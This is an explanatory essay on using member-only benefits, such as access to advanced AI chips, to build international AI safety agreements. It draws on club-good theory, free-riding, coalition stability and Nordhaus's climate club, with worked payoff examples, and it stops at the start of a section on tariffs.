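# Member benefits as a way to build AI agreements: how clubs that reward members and exclude outsiders work

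## What club goods are and why an AI agreement might offer them

An AI agreement can reward states for joining. For example, it could allow only states that accept safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, to have their companies buy the advanced chips needed to train and run such systems. Economists call such an arrangement a club and the reward a club good, which is something that members can share and can deny to outsiders. An AI club is any arrangement in which members accept rules on AI and receive benefits, called member benefits, that are closed to outsiders.

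*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes such an offer in some detail. The United States and its democratic allies, which dominate the supply chain for AI chips, would form the core of the club. Most other states could join if they also committed to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and keeping non-members from undercutting members. The shared benefits are meant to compensate states for the burden that regulation places on their own AI industries. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

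Governments already ration chips, though mostly for other reasons. The closest precedent is the US "diffusion rule", which, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it, gave other governments an incentive to adopt American standards and protections in exchange for American chips. Washington withdrew the rule in May 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export control already works by conditional access, and proposes making safety the condition. In July 2026 the United States gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there licence-free access to advanced chips. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the reasons were help against Iran, trade and investment. In November the Commerce Department restricted sales to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed countries and required licences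 for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, noted that the Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. A government can therefore shut buyers out, but the reported terms of the July and November decisions did not depend on how the buyer's state regulates frontier AI.

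### Public goods and club goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can stop others from using it. A public good is neither. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry, Bob pays for a streetlight but cannot keep his neighbour Sally from benefiting. A lower risk of an AI system causing a worldwide catastrophe is also a public good.

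A club good is excludable but not rival. A cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket, but everyone inside sees the same film. In AI, a standing permission to import advanced chips is a club good, because the exporting government can refuse it and one state's permission takes nothing from another's. The chips themselves are rival, since a chip in one data centre can't also be in another, so strictly they are private goods. Calling them club goods does little harm, because Fraser and Hollander's *On Membership in Clubs* already allows for crowding when it describes club goods as shared but excludable facilities. Excludability matters for an agreement because without it there is nothing to offer in return for joining.

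Excludability depends on technology and law, and it can be lost. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast, but digital technology lets broadcasters exclude people who have not paid. AI models can instead become less excludable. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can choose who uses it. If the developer makes the model open-weight by releasing its trained parameters, anyone can download and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

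The modern theory of club goods starts with the American economist James Buchanan's essay "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965). Economists had until then worked mainly with purely private and purely public goods, and Buchanan wanted a theory of what lies between, such as a swimming pool that several families own together. Each new member lowers the fee for the others but also crowds the water, so the club should keep admitting people until the saving no longer outweighs the crowding. Buchanan thought that most goods fall in this middle range, writing that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness" (quoted in Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities*, 2023).

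Buchanan also had a political motive. *James Buchanan*, a 2021 article on the history of the idea, explains that he wanted a way to supply shared goods in which each person pays exactly what they want to pay, with no outside observer adding up everybody's welfare. This is much of the idea's appeal for treaty design, because no world government can tax states into a safety agreement, and a state will join a club only if it thinks membership is worth what it must give up.

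### Free-riding and Olson's separate incentive

Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Sally pays alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the station doesn't get built, even though both want it.

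A state free-rides on AI safety when its developers skip costly tests that developers elsewhere carry out. It still benefits from the lower risk, and its companies reach the market sooner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* entry distinguishes contributing resources, as when people volunteer for military service, from exercising restraint, as when they limit pollution. AI safety requires both. Money for research is easier to provide than restraint, but the proposals for agreements mostly ask for restraint.

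Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the members of a large group will not necessarily work for a result just because they would all gain from it. They will do so only if someone coerces them or if each receives a separate incentive for doing a share of the work. Olson called such an incentive "selective" because it treats contributors differently from everyone else. It can be a reward or a punishment, which in an AI club means a member benefit or an outsider penalty, a loss that the club imposes on non-members. The chip offer is a benefit for a state that could never buy the chips, but a penalty for a state that buys them freely today and would lose access by staying out.

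By Olson's definition, a selective incentive must be worth more to the member than the member's share of the cost. Bob's share of the radio station is 75. Suppose that anyone who pays also receives something worth 80 that non-payers cannot get:

| Bob's choice | Bob's result if Sally pays | Bob's result if Sally does not |
|---|---|---|
| Does not pay | 100 | 0 |
| Pays, no reward | 25 | −50 |
| Pays and receives a reward worth 80 | 105 | 30 |

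Paying is now the better choice in both columns. A reward of 60 would be too small. Bob would pay if Sally did not (gaining 10 rather than nothing), but he would still leave the whole bill to Sally if she were willing to pay it (gaining 100 rather than 85).

Olson considered selective incentives indispensable only in large, "latent" groups, where no single member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much from the common good that it would supply the good alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member would do that, but the members are few enough to notice what the others do, and cooperation may or may not happen.

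The United States and China, home to most frontier AI development, look like an intermediate group of two, since each watches the other closely and knows that its own defection could make an agreement fail. The many states without a frontier developer look more like a latent group. Olson's argument for member benefits is therefore strongest for the states whose individual participation seems to matter least, and weaker for the two that matter most. This mismatch is less of a problem than it looks, because a state with no AI industry now could still host one later.

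### Two kinds of club

Members of a Buchanan club, such as a swimming pool, produce a good for themselves. Potoski and Prakash (2013) pointed out in *Green Clubs* that many voluntary programmes use the club form for a different purpose. Members of these programmes produce a public good, such as cleaner air, and receive a separate, members-only benefit in return.

The main example is ISO 14001, an international standard for how firms manage their effects on the environment, which 250,000 facilities in 155 countries had adopted by 2010. A firm that joins takes on obligations beyond what the law requires, and its main cost of membership is changing its conduct to meet them. Its neighbours benefit from the cleaner air whether or not they are members. But only members may use the programme's name to show customers, lenders and regulators that they are cleaner than their competitors, and one member's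 use of the name does not reduce its value to the others.

Such clubs can work. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, found that firms certified under ISO 14001 pollute less on average. It is doubtful how far this applies to states, because certified firms are also subject to environmental laws that a government enforces, and no comparable authority enforces a treaty. The standard also requires far less than an agreement to hold back frontier AI would.

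Most proposed AI safety clubs resemble ISO 14001 in that they reward members for doing something that also benefits outsiders. In O'Keefe's proposal, members would regulate their own developers, which protects everyone, and would get chips and shared benefits as an incentive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require much more of members, since it would prohibit AI training above a set scale, under a coalition led by the United States and China. But it uses the same kind of incentive. Only parties could buy AI chips, and the coalition could also offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, likewise treats lower risk as the main purpose and benefits such as a joint research initiative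 as extra incentives to sign.

One exception is the "Frontier AI Collaborative" discussed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), through which countries would jointly develop or buy access to advanced systems that few could afford alone. This is close to Buchanan's pool, at least if only members get access. The collaborative could be a club's whole purpose, or a safety agreement could offer participation in it as a reward for joining.

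An AI safety club remains exposed to whatever outsiders build, whereas a swimming club loses nothing when its neighbours don't swim. A swimming club can also check at the gate whether a swimmer has paid. Members of an AI safety club contribute by following its rules, which is harder to observe than a fee, so a member may take the benefit and skimp on the rules. Potoski and Prakash also describe a tension between strict standards and a large membership, because the more a club demands, the fewer will find the reward sufficient.

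### Why safety cannot be its own reward

A club cannot use safety from an AI catastrophe as its member benefit, however valuable that safety is, because outsiders get it too. Suppose that members' rules prevent the release of a system that would have helped someone start a pandemic, or that would have escaped its developers' control. Neither harm would have stopped at the members' borders, so the rules also protect people elsewhere. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare this safety to a stable climate, whose benefits nobody can restrict to particular countries. They expect each company or state to take fewer precautions than would be best for all, because it bears the whole cost of its own precautions and gets only a fraction of the benefit.

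An agreement therefore has to attach something else to its safety rules, much as William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club attaches tariffs to cuts in emissions. Blomquist and colleagues note that although AI safety is not excludable, several inputs to it are, including computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent. Research findings can be excludable for a while, but they tend to spread through open publication. Some safety tools also make AI systems more capable, which gives states a motive to keep them private.

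Some benefits that a club can withhold make poor rewards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that even competitors have an interest in sharing certain safety information, because AI is not confined by borders. If a club withheld a good test for dangerous capabilities from a rival, the rival's systems would be less safe, and the club's own members would be exposed to them. Withholding chips does not have this drawback and may slow the rival down, which helps explain why chips come up so often in these proposals.

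Even states that fear an AI catastrophe may need a reward to join an agreement. A state can believe in the danger and also believe, correctly, that its own signature will barely change it. Fear alone does not give that state a reason to sign, because Olson's argument applies even when a group agrees unanimously on the common good. Fear is more likely to be enough for a state whose own restraint decides whether a catastrophe happens, because free-riding would endanger that state itself. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks better, with benefits and, if necessary, sanctions as additional means. The offer of chips could also attract a state that doubts the danger altogether.

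### From everyone's consent to one accession at a time

Two easily confused obstacles make AI agreements harder than most. The first is the unanimity problem, in which cooperation brings no benefit until every required party takes part. A road across ten farms is useless until the tenth farmer agrees, so that farmer can hold out for a better price. The second is the weakest-link problem, in which the least careful actor sets the level of safety for everyone at any given moment. If a dyke protects ten farms, its lowest stretch determines whether they flood.

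Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused frontier AI development, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the pause would probably hold for a couple of years, until the next closest actor caught up. They conclude that an effective halt must extend to all countries, but their figures also support a milder reading, that incomplete membership gains time, and gains more when the right states join. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that coordination works only as far as it covers the actors and activities behind a given hazard. The number of members is a poor measure of that coverage. An agreement may not need dozens of states, yet still fail because it lacks one indispensable party, an actor without which it cannot achieve its purpose. Scher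 and colleagues regard the United States and China as essential in this sense.

States join a club by accession, which means that each decides for itself whether to join an existing agreement on its stated terms. The founders can therefore start without waiting for every state to agree, and each later state can weigh the rules against the benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that a club of like-minded countries reaches decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist others afterwards. In AI, those others may include the weakest link or a state the agreement cannot work without. The central question is whether benefits closed to outsiders can persuade enough of the right states to join, one at a time, to achieve what a deal requiring everyone's consent at once would.

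## Testing whether member benefits can replace unanimity

Whether states can build an AI agreement by joining one at a time depends on when its shared benefit appears. The shared benefit is what the agreement exists to produce, such as a lower risk of catastrophe, and outsiders enjoy it too. It may grow with each new member, appear once membership reaches a threshold, or appear only when every state has joined. A member benefit has to achieve something different in each case.

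### When the shared benefit arrives

Economists usually assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. If states agree to test new AI models for dangerous abilities, for example, each state that joins makes a dangerous release somewhat less likely, whatever the others do. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, so each contributor has a veto. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. A safety technique that every developer could copy once one laboratory had found it would follow the best-shot rule, so it would need research funding more than many members.

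A threshold agreement, which works once enough states have joined, falls between the sum and weakest-link cases. Suppose that each of ten states loses 6 by joining, and that all ten gain 10 once seven have joined. If six states are in, a seventh comes out 4 ahead by joining, but an eighth would lose 6 and gain nothing. Membership can therefore settle at seven, with the other three states benefiting without joining. Any seven states will do, so each would rather be one of the three outside. Membership can also stay at zero, because the first state to join would lose 6.

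Hirshleifer showed that the usual undersupply of public goods is much milder under the weakest-link rule, even though the rule looks like the worst case for voluntary cooperation. Anyone who contributes less lowers the level for everyone, including themselves, so there is little to free-ride on. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supported this.

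This reassurance depends on the parties wanting roughly the same level of safety. In *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2020) found that states under the weakest-link rule need an agreement only if they differ, and that cooperation then fails unless some of them compensate others. The working paper of the same title gives the control of money laundering as an example. A country content with lax banking controls has no reason of its own to tighten them, and stricter countries cannot do it for that country.

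A halt to frontier AI development comes close to the weakest-link rule but does not fit it exactly. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a halt by the United States and China alone would gain time, so some of the benefit comes before every country joins.

### Ten states that all need one another

Suppose joining costs each of ten states 6, which might be the profit its developers give up. Each state gains 10 if all ten join and nothing if any state stays out. The table shows what one state gets, with and without a member benefit worth 7 that the club can provide at any size.

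| The state's choice | All nine others join | At least one other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 | 0 |
| Joins, no member benefit | 4 | −6 |
| Joins, member benefit of 7 | 11 | 1 |

Without the member benefit there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no state gains by changing its own choice alone. If everyone is in, a state that leaves gives up 4. If everyone is out, a state that joins loses 6. All ten states would prefer that everyone be in, but a state that joins before the others risks that loss.

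A small member benefit does little when an agreement needs every state to join. Without one, a state can expect to gain from joining only if it thinks the chance that all nine others will join is above 60%. If the nine decide independently, each must be about 94% likely to join. A member benefit of 3 would halve the required chance to 30%, but each of the nine would still have to be about 87% likely to join.

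With the benefit of 7, a state gets at least 1 by joining, whatever the others do, so the club can start with two members and let the rest join when they choose. Each state can also see that the other nine have the same reason to join, so it can expect the shared 10 as well. Once all ten are in, the club could stop providing the member benefit, because a state that left would still lose 4. A minimum participation clause, under which no state has any obligations until enough have signed, would remove the risk of going first without a member benefit, but it would also postpone all restraint until then.

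If members funded the benefit of 7 themselves, each paying 7 into a fund and getting 7 back, joining would be no more attractive than before. The benefit must be worth more to its recipients than what its suppliers give up, as when a government lets a company sell chips that the company wanted to sell anyway.

Now suppose that one of the ten could gain 12 by racing ahead with AI development while the other nine hold back. If it joins, it receives 10 from the shared benefit and 7 from the club, pays 6, and gives up the 12:

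10 + 7 − 6 − 12 = −1

The tenth state therefore stays out. The other nine still join, since each gets 1 from membership alone, but the club provides none of the shared safety benefit for which they founded it. To change this, the tenth state's reward must rise by more than 1, to above 8. Extra rewards for the other nine would not help, because they have already joined.

The nine could easily make up the difference, since they gain 10 each, or 90 in total, when the tenth joins, and the tenth needs only a little over 1. But the tenth state can work this out too, and may hold out for much more. Any amount between 1 and 90 would leave both sides better off, so the outcome depends on bargaining, and states no longer simply join on the agreement's stated terms. Offering every member the higher reward would keep the terms equal, but the club would then have to give all ten states the increase to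 persuade one of them.

A treaty that needs every party can deter violations by letting any of them end it. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter the economist Scott Barrett wrote for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes a treaty that did this. By the start of the twentieth century, hunters had nearly wiped out the fur seals of the North Pacific. The seals bred on Russian and American territory, while Canadian and Japanese ships killed them at sea. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (for Canada) banned hunting at sea, and Russia and the United States agreed to give Japan and Britain a share of the skins, which a later version of the treaty set at 15%. If someone broke the rules and the parties could not agree on a remedy, any party could give notice to end the whole treaty, and it would lapse nine months later.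 Every party would lose if the treaty ended, so each had a strong reason to comply.

When a treaty cannot survive without a particular state, that state has bargaining power over the others before it joins and a reason to stay afterwards, because leaving would end the treaty. The fur seal treaty handled this bargaining by compensating the states that gave something up. But it had only four parties, and none of them could hope to gain a decisive advantage over the rest by cheating. A state that expected such an advantage from AI would not fear the end of the treaty as much.

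The size of the gain from racing in AI is disputed. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, defeats its own purpose. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, loss of control would endanger the state that built the system, and whoever controlled it could overpower that state's own institutions. They conclude that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. On this view, racing alone in the ten-state example is actually worth less than the 11 from joining, and no state is in the position of the tenth.

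Governments may overestimate the gain from racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also warns about racing, but it quotes President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A state acts on the gain it expects, so it will stay out of the club if it believes racing is worth 12, even if that belief is mistaken. Better evidence about the dangers might then do more than a larger reward to persuade it to join.

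If Katzke and Futerman are right, states mainly lack assurance that others are holding back, which is why the two propose verification. A member benefit can replace that assurance only if it is larger than what a state would lose by holding back while a rival raced. In the example, that loss was 6, so a benefit of 7 was enough. If a state feared for its survival, no plausible supply of chips would be enough.

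### Clubs that grow and clubs that unravel

In many agreements no single state is indispensable, and the difficulty is free-riding. Suppose again that joining lowers a state's payoff by 6, but that each member's restraint raises the payoff of all ten states by 1, including those that don't join. If all ten join, each ends up with 4. But a state gets back only 1 of the 6 it gives up, so joining leaves it 5 worse off whatever the others do, and no state joins. Under unanimity, by contrast, a state wanted to join if all the others did.

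Let the club now offer a member benefit that grows with its size, so that each member of a club of *m* states receives *m*. Access to a common market or a pool of shared research might behave roughly like this. The entrant that brings the club to size *m* receives *m* from the club and 1 from its own restraint, and pays 6. It already enjoyed the results of the other members' restraint as an outsider, so these do not count. Its gain from joining is therefore

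*m* + 1 − 6 = *m* − 5

The third member loses 2 by joining, and the eighth gains 3. The tipping point is five members. Smaller clubs collapse because each member does better by leaving, and larger clubs grow until all ten states have joined. In a club of exactly five, members are indifferent between staying and leaving, but a sixth state would gain 1 by joining.

A club can unravel even though every member is better off than if the club had never existed. In a club of four, each member receives 4 from the club and 4 from the members' restraint and gives up 6, which leaves it with 2, compared with nothing if there were no club. But if it leaves and the other three stay, it gets 3. The next member also gains by leaving, and so on until no members are left. So it isn't enough for a government to show that the agreement as a whole benefits its country.

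Economists use this comparison to define a stable coalition. Write In(*m*) for what a member gets in a club of *m* states, and Out(*m*) for what an outsider gets when the club has *m* members. The club is stable if both of these hold:

- In(*m*) ≥ Out(*m* − 1), so that no member gains by leaving;
- Out(*m*) ≥ In(*m* + 1), so that no outsider gains by joining.

In the example, In(*m*) is 2*m* − 6 and Out(*m*) is *m*. An empty club is stable because the first state to join would get −4 instead of 0. A full club is also stable because a member gets 14 and would get 9 by leaving. (The condition about outsiders doesn't apply when there are none.) No size in between meets both conditions. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces the two conditions to a 1983 analysis of price-fixing cartels, where each firm likewise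 wants the others to hold back while it sells more. The conditions cover only moves by a single state while the rest stay where they are.

A designer can lower the tipping point by adding a benefit that doesn't depend on the club's size. If every member also received a fixed 2, the gain from joining would be *m* − 3, and the tipping point would fall to three states. A fixed benefit of more than 4 would remove the tipping point, since even the first state would gain by joining.

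Whether a club has a tipping point depends on whether joining pays for the first state and for the last. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, worked out the possibilities for a club whose members contribute to a public good and put tariffs on states that do not:

| Joining pays if no other state has joined | Joining pays if all others have joined | Result |
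|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All join |
| No | Yes | All join or none does, with a tipping point between |
| Yes | No | Some join and the rest stay out |
| No | No | None joins |

The ten states that need one another start in the second row, and the benefit of 7 moves them to the first. The free-riding example starts in the bottom row, and the growing benefit moves it only to the second, where success depends on getting past five members.

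These results assume that outsiders accept the tariffs without answering them. If they retaliate, Barrett and Dannenberg found, only the second and fourth rows remain, so the best that a club can hope for is a tipping point. With *n* states, joining pays once the number of other states in the club exceeds

(*n* − 1)/2 + *s*/(2*t*)

where *s* is what a state saves by not contributing to the public good, and *t* is how much more free trade with one partner is worth than a tariff war with it. Because *s*/(2*t*) is always above zero, more than half of the other states must be in before joining pays. A cautious government that thinks each of the others as likely to join as not will stay out. The result is about tariffs, and a benefit that leaves outsiders no worse off than before gives them less cause to retaliate.

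The same researchers tested tipping points on students in Germany, who played in groups of five for a few cents a point. In one version, players earned more by joining once three of the other four had joined. In another, trade was worth less, and players earned more by joining only if all four others did. Any single player could switch the group from the ordinary game to the one that linked trade to the public good. In the version with the lower tipping point, 19 of 20 groups tried the linked game and 15 of those coordinated very successfully. In the other version, all 20 groups tried it and fewer than half succeeded. Students playing for such small sums don't represent governments well. Still, the groups often failed when success needed all five players, even though the players had complete information, identical interests and repeated chances to learn, all of which states would lack.

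### Why self-enforcing treaties stay small

A treaty between states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member finds it worthwhile to remain. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little better than each country acting alone. Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, use Barrett's name for this finding, the "paradox of cooperation". Either the stable group is small, or it is large but cooperation adds little.

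*The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995) illustrates the reasoning with ten identical countries that cut pollution, each of which benefits from the total cut. A country acting alone cuts 40 units. Countries in a treaty choose the cuts that are best for the members jointly, so each member cuts more as membership grows, from 120 units in a treaty of three to 400 in a treaty of ten. The reward needed to keep a member in is what it would get by leaving minus what it gets by staying.

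| Members | Each member gets | It would get by leaving | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 0 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 6,200 | 600 |
| 6 | 8,800 | 11,800 | 3,000 |
| 8 | 13,600 | 20,600 | 7,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 32,600 | 12,600 |

Three countries join and the other seven free-ride. The total for all ten rises from 38,000 without a treaty to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

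A member that leaves a treaty of three goes back to a cut of 40 units. This saves it 1,600 in costs, but its own extra pollution costs it 800, so its net saving is 800. The two remaining members then reduce their cuts from 120 units each to 80, and their extra pollution costs the leaver 800, which cancels out the saving. For a member that leaves a treaty of ten, the net saving is 16,200, and the reaction of the other nine costs it only 3,600. The others' reaction is the only punishment for leaving, and the larger the treaty, the more the saving exceeds it.

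Barrett's equations also show how large a member benefit must be to overcome this. In the FAO example, the reward that keeps a treaty of *m* members together is 200 × (*m* − 1) × (*m* − 3). For full membership among *n* countries, it equals a fraction (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1) of what each country gains from full cooperation. With ten countries the fraction is 78%, and with a hundred it is 98%. Doubling the value of the shared benefit to each country quadruples both the reward needed and the gain from full cooperation. A club that asks its members to do everything that would be best for the group must therefore offer each of them something almost as valuable as the public good.

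Barrett also examined whether long-term relationships could sustain cooperation, since a state that cheats today can expect others to cheat tomorrow. A threat to end cooperation for ever would be enough in theory, but nobody should believe it, because after a breach all the countries would gain by renegotiating and starting again. With only believable threats, the paradox returned. In a model of rich countries paying to conserve biodiversity abroad, the largest group that could sustain full cooperation shrank from 71 countries to 23, 7 and 3 as conservation became more expensive, while the gain from full cooperation (calculated for 20 countries) rose from 0.02 to 1.7, 124 and 1,823. Barrett's explanation, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, is that large gains tend to come with strong temptations to free-ride, which only stiff penalties can deter, and stiff penalties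 often hurt the countries that impose them.

Member benefits change the result because Barrett's small treaties produce only the public good. A reward that outsiders cannot get raises the payoff from membership without changing the payoff from leaving. In the ten-country example, a reward of 3,000 would bring membership to six, and a reward of 12,600 would bring it to ten. Trade can provide the reward or an equivalent penalty. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that a credible threat of sanctions may sustain full cooperation if a minimum participation clause accompanies it, and that members then never have to carry out the threat. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) ran simulations with two different groups of countries and found that an embargo on outsiders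 sometimes stabilised a global agreement but could also be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

Asking less of members also reduces the reward needed to keep them. Suppose that all ten countries agreed to cut 80 units each, instead of the 400 that would be best for them jointly, and that the others kept to this even if one left. A country that left would gain only 200, so a reward of 200 would be enough to keep it in. Each country would get 7,200 from the public good, for a total of 72,000, which is more than the 57,200 that three ambitious members achieve. A modest rule with a modest reward can therefore do more than a strict rule that few accept. This works because a partial cut in pollution still brings some benefit. A safety rule that stops most dangerous AI training runs but permits the one that causes a catastrophe would have no such partial value.

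Modest rules can also end up requiring nothing of members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, pointed out that nearly every state had joined the UN's framework convention on climate change and that compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require any of them to cut emissions. A treaty has to attract members and make them comply while still requiring something substantial of them.

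The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most obvious challenge to Barrett's pessimism because it has both many members and strict rules. It also bans trade in those chemicals with non-members. Barrett suggested in a 1995 report that the protocol might not be an exception. By an official American estimate, the United States would gain about $1,373 billion by making the required cuts alone, at a cost of $21 billion, so it had reason to act with or without a treaty. This is a weaker explanation of why countries with less to gain acted. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Wagner (2015), who found that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt because of the trade restriction. The protocol is therefore some evidence that restricting trade with non-members can bring in states one at a time, though in this case the largest economy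 needed little persuading.

Real states also differ, which can help. Finus and McGinty found that even full membership can be stable, with very large gains, if those who benefit most compensate those who would otherwise leave. Their test compares the total that members get inside the agreement with the sum of what each would get by being the only one to leave. If the first total is at least as large, some division of the gains will keep everyone in. Barrett's ten identical countries fail the test, because they get 200,000 inside and the sum for leaving is 326,000. No division of the gains can hold them together, so a reward has to come from outside the public good. The ten states that need one another pass, even with no member benefit and with one state that could gain 12 by racing. Together they get 40 inside, while the sum for leaving is only 12, because no state except the racer would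 get anything by leaving.

Keeping free-riding states in an agreement requires a member benefit, because the shared good doesn't create enough value to pay them all to stay. If a single indispensable state holds out, the others can pay it from the gains its participation creates, provided they trust it to keep its side of the bargain.

### A test for designers

Before choosing a reward, a designer should ask whether the shared benefit arrives before everyone has joined. An agreement on testing AI models probably brings some benefit early, since each country that adopts the tests reduces the number of unsafe releases. A ban on building superintelligence brings only part of its benefit early, because incomplete membership gains time without removing the danger. If the shared benefit arrives only once everyone has joined, the member benefit has to make up for everything members give up by joining,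 for as long as recruitment takes. The club also needs members that would accept the terms for the member benefit alone, as the nine states in the example did.

The club must also withstand the harm that outsiders do in the meantime. If a racing state endangers members and non-members equally, the danger gives no member a reason to leave, because leaving would not reduce it. But members may suffer more than non-members, because they have held back their own companies and so lose markets or military strength to the racer. Suppose that the cost of 6 and the benefit of 7 are yearly amounts, and that this extra harm is 0.25 in the first year and grows by 0.25 each year. The harm uses up the margin of 1 in the fourth year, and from the fifth year each member does better by leaving, so the club has about four years to win over or slow down the racer. A larger benefit would give the club more time,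 as would a benefit such as chips, because withholding chips also slows the outsider.

The designer should then remove each state in turn from the list of expected members and ask whether the rest could still achieve the purpose. If they could not, that state is indispensable. For a halt to frontier AI, at least the United States and China are indispensable. Rewards designed for everyone else may mean little to such states. Permission to buy American chips, for instance, is worth nothing to the United States. The terms that would bring in an indispensable state depend on what it thinks it could win by racing and whether it believes its rival will hold back. A club can recruit the remaining states one at a time, but it must reach a bargain with each indispensable state before the harm from racing exceeds what membership is worth to the others.

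## Setting rewards and penalties: what climate clubs teach

The most detailed economic work on how large a club's rewards or penalties must be is about climate change, where each country pays for its own emission cuts but the whole world shares the benefit. Most of it builds on economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club that taxes imports from non-members.

### How Nordhaus's climate club works

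In the club Nordhaus proposed in *Climate Clubs* (2015), members agree on a minimum price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, such as $25. Each member can reach that price through a tax, a market in emission permits or both. Members also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, but do not apply it to one another's goods. Nordhaus assumes that non-members do not retaliate.

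Without a club, a government that considers only its own country's interest will choose a low carbon price. The social cost of carbon is the damage that one more tonne does to the world as a whole, and such a government counts only the part that falls on its own country. In the simplest version of Nordhaus's model,

a country's own carbon price = its share of world output × the global social cost of carbon

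A country with a tenth of world output would therefore choose a carbon price of $2.50 if the global social cost were $25. Given countries' actual sizes, the average price would be about 12% of the price that would be best for everyone.

To model who would join, Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions, some of them single countries, such as China and India, and others groups of countries. A region joins if membership leaves it better off, counting the cost of its emission cuts, climate damage and tariffs. A computer program searched for clubs whose membership no region or group of regions would want to change. This test is stricter than the one for a stable coalition, which considers one state at a time. Nordhaus tried 44 combinations of four carbon prices and 11 tariffs, which ranged from 0% to 10%. The carbon price always equalled the assumed global social cost, so a higher price also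 meant more damage from each tonne emitted.

The American case shows how the tariff changes a region's decision. Suppose the carbon price is $25 and all other high-income countries have joined. The table gives the net effect on the United States in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | US stays out | US joins | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4% | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

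The tariff both penalizes outsiders and benefits members. By joining, the United States avoids a loss of $15.6 billion from other members' tariffs. It also gains $36.7 billion by charging tariffs itself, because a large buyer that taxes imports can push foreign sellers to lower their prices. That gain shrinks as the club grows and fewer outsiders are left to tax. Once every region has joined, the gain disappears, and only the threat of the tariff keeps members from leaving.

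With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. With a tariff, the outcome depended on how much the club asked of its members:

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All regions, with a tariff of 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Nine of 15 regions at 1%; all of them at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | About three regions at 2%; 13 of 15 at 6% |
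| $100 | 72% | About four regions at 9%; never all, even at 10% |

Six of the 44 combinations, all at the two higher prices, produced no stable club, and membership kept cycling among similar groups. At medium tariffs, a $100 target led to a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff rather than join.

In Nordhaus's model, doubling the carbon price roughly quadruples the net cost of joining, because it doubles the cut in emissions and each further tonne is more expensive to avoid than the last. For the United States, that cost is $8.2 billion a year at a carbon price of $25. By the same rule, it would be about $33 billion at $50 and $131 billion at $100. But the 4% tariff makes joining worth about $52 billion whatever the carbon price, if other regions' choices stay the same. That is more than the cost of joining at $50 but far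 below the cost at $100.

The regions that joined least often were those where cutting emissions was expensive compared with what they stood to lose in trade. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, the European Union joined in 83%, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and South Africa, whose economy is very carbon-intensive, in 45%.

### Why the tariff ignores carbon content

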